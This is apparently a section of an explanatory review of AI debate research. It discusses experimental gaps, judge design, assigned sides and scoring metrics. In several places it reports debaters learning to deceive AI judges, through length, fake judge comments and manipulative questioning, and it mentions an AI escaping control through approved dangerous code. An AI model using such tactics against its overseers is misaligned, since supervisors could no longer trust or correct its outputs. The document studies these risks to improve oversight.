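Anthropic deliberately left recursion out of its 2023 plan for debate research. The judge reads one continuous transcript and weighs the whole argument, which is not split into a tree of sub-claims or narrowed to a single crux. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle than recursive debate, but accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others might be impossible. It also had a practical reason to keep debates short, because its models had often failed to engage with their opponents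 over several rounds in earlier attempts.

Current models can sustain an argument, but longer debates are still expensive in some experiments. Arcadia Alignment, the group behind the best-of-N experiments, needed about $500 per question for debates that ended with the proposer's reply. Adding 20 responses to every reply would require another million texts, which would cost nearly $10,000 per question at the same rate. Full training can avoid this expense. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of each debate at random, sample several versions of it, and play out each version once.

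Without recursion, debate can look less useful than it is. Under the original rules, a critic who finds a sign error in line 4 of a solution has settled the debate, but in the DeepMind experiment an error in line 9 might cancel the first one and leave the final answer right. Results on final answers therefore probably understate how well debate would do on tasks where the reasoning matters.

The same omission makes it hard to observe debate's best-known weakness, the obfuscated argument. Such an argument has more steps than either debater can search, so it is unlikely to fit in a short solution to a competition problem. Irving complained that follow-up experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", which left researchers with little reason to study it in detail.

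A rough calculation supports the complaint. Judges were right in 84% of 154 story debates in the 2023 study, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If obfuscated arguments defeated the honest side on one question in 20, accuracy would fall by only about four points, too little for a study of that size to detect. A larger study of the same stories would not help much if a short quotation could still settle most questions.

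Irving also wants experimenters to set a high standard for success, as the physics team did when it aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time. Many later studies instead looked for a statistically significant lead over a baseline. Detecting a small lead takes many debates, so each one has to use few resources and tends to be short and shallow. Irving seems right about this, and published studies provide very little evidence about how often obfuscated arguments would arise in real research.

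### Debaters who have not learned to win

The argument that debate favors honesty depends on debaters playing almost perfectly, but most experiments used models that were only prompted to argue, not trained to. This is partly because training two opponents together takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, to a quarter of its value in ordinary training. Only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, so debate took longer to reach peak performance. The proposer and critic shared weights, which saved memory but meant that learning one role could interfere with learning the other.

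Untrained debaters sometimes make debate look worse than it is. To save money, Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics had to think aloud. A critic would often announce several flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could think first would argue more convincingly for the same flaw.

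More often, the lack of training probably makes debate look too good. An untrained model has had no practice at finding the judge's weaknesses, so it may miss the most effective deceptive arguments. A critic that DeepMind trained without a word limit soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Experiments with untrained critics had shown little sign of this problem. Arnesen and colleagues expect better debaters to produce better verdicts, provided their skill at refuting arguments keeps pace with their skill at making them. Testing whether it does requires training both skills.

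Training can make debaters more misleading, but it can do the same to a single adviser with no critic. Experiments with untrained models may therefore overestimate how accurate judges will be after a debate, yet underestimate how much debate improves on a single adviser. In the DeepMind runs, much of debate's advantage appeared late in training, when the model without a critic had learned to fool the judge.

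Julian Michael, who led the 2023 story debates, pointed out a related gap in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). Experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, but the aim is to train models that give more accurate answers themselves. Kenton and colleagues began to fill this gap in 2026, but only for competition mathematics.

### People in the training loop

Human judges are missing from training mainly because they are slow. If a training run has 50,000 debates and a person needs ten minutes to judge each one, the judging takes more than 8,000 hours. Irving and colleagues proposed a reward model as a substitute and thought it could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to this design by using a judge trained on human verdicts.

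Michael expected debate to need as much investment in human feedback as companies already put into RLHF, partly because the models of 2024 were poor debaters and judges. Models have since improved at both. But a more capable AI judge may still make different mistakes from a person, and training rewards debaters for exploiting their judge's mistakes.

Results from an AI judge are hard to apply to people, who may be fooled by different things. A person would probably notice a solution that contains fake comments from the judge, a trick that worked well on DeepMind's AI judge, but might be swayed by jargon that wouldn't sway an AI. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so a human overseeing a superhuman model might face quite different failures. The experiment is closer to real use if companies supervise newer models with older ones, as they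 expect.

Researchers could train debaters against an AI judge, then ask people to judge a few hundred debates from the end of training. At ten minutes each, 300 debates would take 50 hours. The results would show whether arguments that fool the AI judge also fool people, but not what debaters would learn if people judged them during training.

### Why experimenters assign sides

Models that can choose their answers are usually right on questions easy enough to have reliable answer keys. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. A study of 100 such problems would give the judge fewer than ten wrong answers to catch. Assigning one debater to the wrong side ensures that every debate includes an argument for a wrong answer.

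Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in their first tests. They reasoned that if an honest debater can beat any liar, a debater trained to play optimally would be honest. This is a good reason to assign sides only if the liars are good at lying.

Models may refuse to defend a falsehood or do it half-heartedly. Refusals were one of the main problems Anthropic hoped to avoid in its early tests. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told their debaters that the whole experiment would be invalid unless they argued as well as they could. Such instructions can prevent refusals without making a model a skilled liar, and if the wrong side argues badly, debate will seem more effective than it is.

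Assigning sides can also make debate look worse than it is. If the original game worked, both debaters would usually give the right answer, and the judge would rarely hear a determined defence of a wrong one. In a study with assigned sides, the judge hears such a defence every time. The study's accuracy figure is best read as a measure of how well debate resists a liar rather than a forecast of how often a trained system would be right.

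The newer format of a proposer and a critic restores only some of the freedom. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in early runs, but this worked no better than having no critic. They also told the proposer that every question was solvable. That was reasonable for competition problems, but it means the experiment cannot test the hope in the 2018 proposal that debate would teach a model to admit ignorance. Anthropic's plan allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete case, partly so that the judge would not have to choose between two obfuscated arguments.

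When debaters choose their own answers, both may be wrong, a problem that assigning sides hides. If the council spent £8.7 million and the debaters say £9.2 million and £9.5 million, sound objections will defeat both answers. Rewarding the £9.2 million answer might still move the model in the right direction, but a judge who doesn't know the true figure can't tell that it is closer. Michael thought researchers had paid too little attention to such cases.

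### Questions with known answers

Researchers use mathematics, code and stories because they need to know when the judge is wrong. Suitable questions are scarce even in these areas. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed the available tests and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. In 2023 Anthropic thought a shortage of tasks and data was the biggest obstacle to better results.

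This omission probably makes debate look too good. A judge can trace what happens when a critic gives an input that breaks a program, but has nothing so definite to check when the critic objects that a research plan is too ambitious. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or plausible ones when there is no objective answer. OpenAI's work on book summaries was the only large trial in the table that avoided answer keys, and it relied on people who had read the books.

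The 2018 proposal also covers questions about values, which create a further difficulty. Some researchers hope that a truthful model could tell people what they ought to do, but Michael rejects this idea. A judge can check whether a model followed an instruction, but the instruction may not express what the person wanted. What the person wanted may also differ from what they would want after thinking about it. Since people have different values, no single debater could know which considerations matter to all of them.

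Suppose a resident asks for the bus route with the shortest journey time. Debate could establish which route is fastest, but the resident might care more about avoiding a change of buses, and might realise this only after trying the route. Michael suggests an experiment in which an AI system helps people reflect on what they want and write better instructions. Afterwards, they say whether the new instructions are an improvement. The experiment has no answer key, and Michael acknowledges that someone the AI had manipulated might also say the instructions had improved.

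### Stopping after one round of amplification

The reasons for leaving out repeated amplification are less well documented. One reason is probably the work involved, since people have to demonstrate how to split questions and combine the answers. A mistake in an early round also enters the training data for later ones, so a team might run several rounds before discovering that the first was faulty.

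Developers also had an easier alternative, since models kept improving through ordinary training on results and longer context windows removed much of the need to split up documents. OpenAI's work on book summaries gave them little reason to prefer decomposition, because training on the higher levels of the tree brought no clear benefit.

A single round gives very little evidence about whether the loop would work, because later rounds could add less accuracy or even reduce it. Suppose help from copies of the model adds three percentage points of accuracy in the first round and imperfect imitation loses one, for a net gain of two. If the benefit of the help then halves each round while the loss stays the same, the second round adds half a point and the third subtracts a quarter of a point.

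The trials are old, and their disappointing results may be due more to the workers and model they used than to decomposition. The relay depended on volunteers with no training in working this way, and the book summaries depended on GPT-3. But better results with a modern model would still not show that each round improves on the last.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to how most debate studies measure success. They prefer their agent score difference, which measures how much better it pays a model to argue for the truth. The logarithmic version described earlier becomes infinite if the judge's confidence falls to zero, so their experiment scored confidence by squared error instead. After some algebra, this version comes to

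ASD = 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)]

The two confidences mean the same as before, and the maximum score is 2. A judge who believes everything scores 0, because lying to that judge works as well as telling the truth.

They tested 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The debaters and advisers were stronger models, some of which had a calculator.

| Method | ASD | Difference in the judge's confidence |
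|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge without an adviser | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate gave honesty the largest advantage, but debate's lead over the judge alone was modest. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument without questions from the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that letting the judge question the adviser gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. The study used one judge and easy problems, so it demonstrates the measure more than it provides strong evidence about debate.

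The objection matters most for the baselines. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side is honest, so the agent score difference and the judge's accuracy give the same information. Past results for such debates remain valid, but debate's advantage over consultancy or over no adviser might change. Researchers can also use the agent score difference to compare debate with very different forms of oversight without guessing how often an adviser would lie.

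Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that an average can hide rare but disastrous mistakes. If a judge rejects 999 pieces of dangerous code and approves one, the average hardly changes, but that one piece might let an AI system escape its developers' control. They recommend measuring the worst cases too, which takes far more than 100 questions.

### The case for starting simple

Arcadia Alignment defends starting with tasks that have clear answers by arguing that if training with debate cannot improve a model on those, it almost certainly won't work on vaguer ones. Simple tasks also let researchers change one part of a debate at a time and see how accuracy changes. This is a sensible way to begin, but scoring only final answers can put debate at a disadvantage, so a failure on mathematics would not rule out success on tasks where the judge scores the reasoning.

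Some of the omitted features may be unnecessary. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from making the critic choose its most damaging critiques. Early tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding for human judges. If such results hold on harder tasks, a useful form of debate could be much simpler and easier to run than the original proposal.

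So far, though, researchers have mostly tested these features in settings where they were unlikely to help much. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that extra turns made no difference, but noted that in theory they should help only on problems more complex than the ones tested. Arcadia Alignment likewise suspects that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one. It plans to move to tasks that are harder to verify, and is particularly interested in rules that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims.
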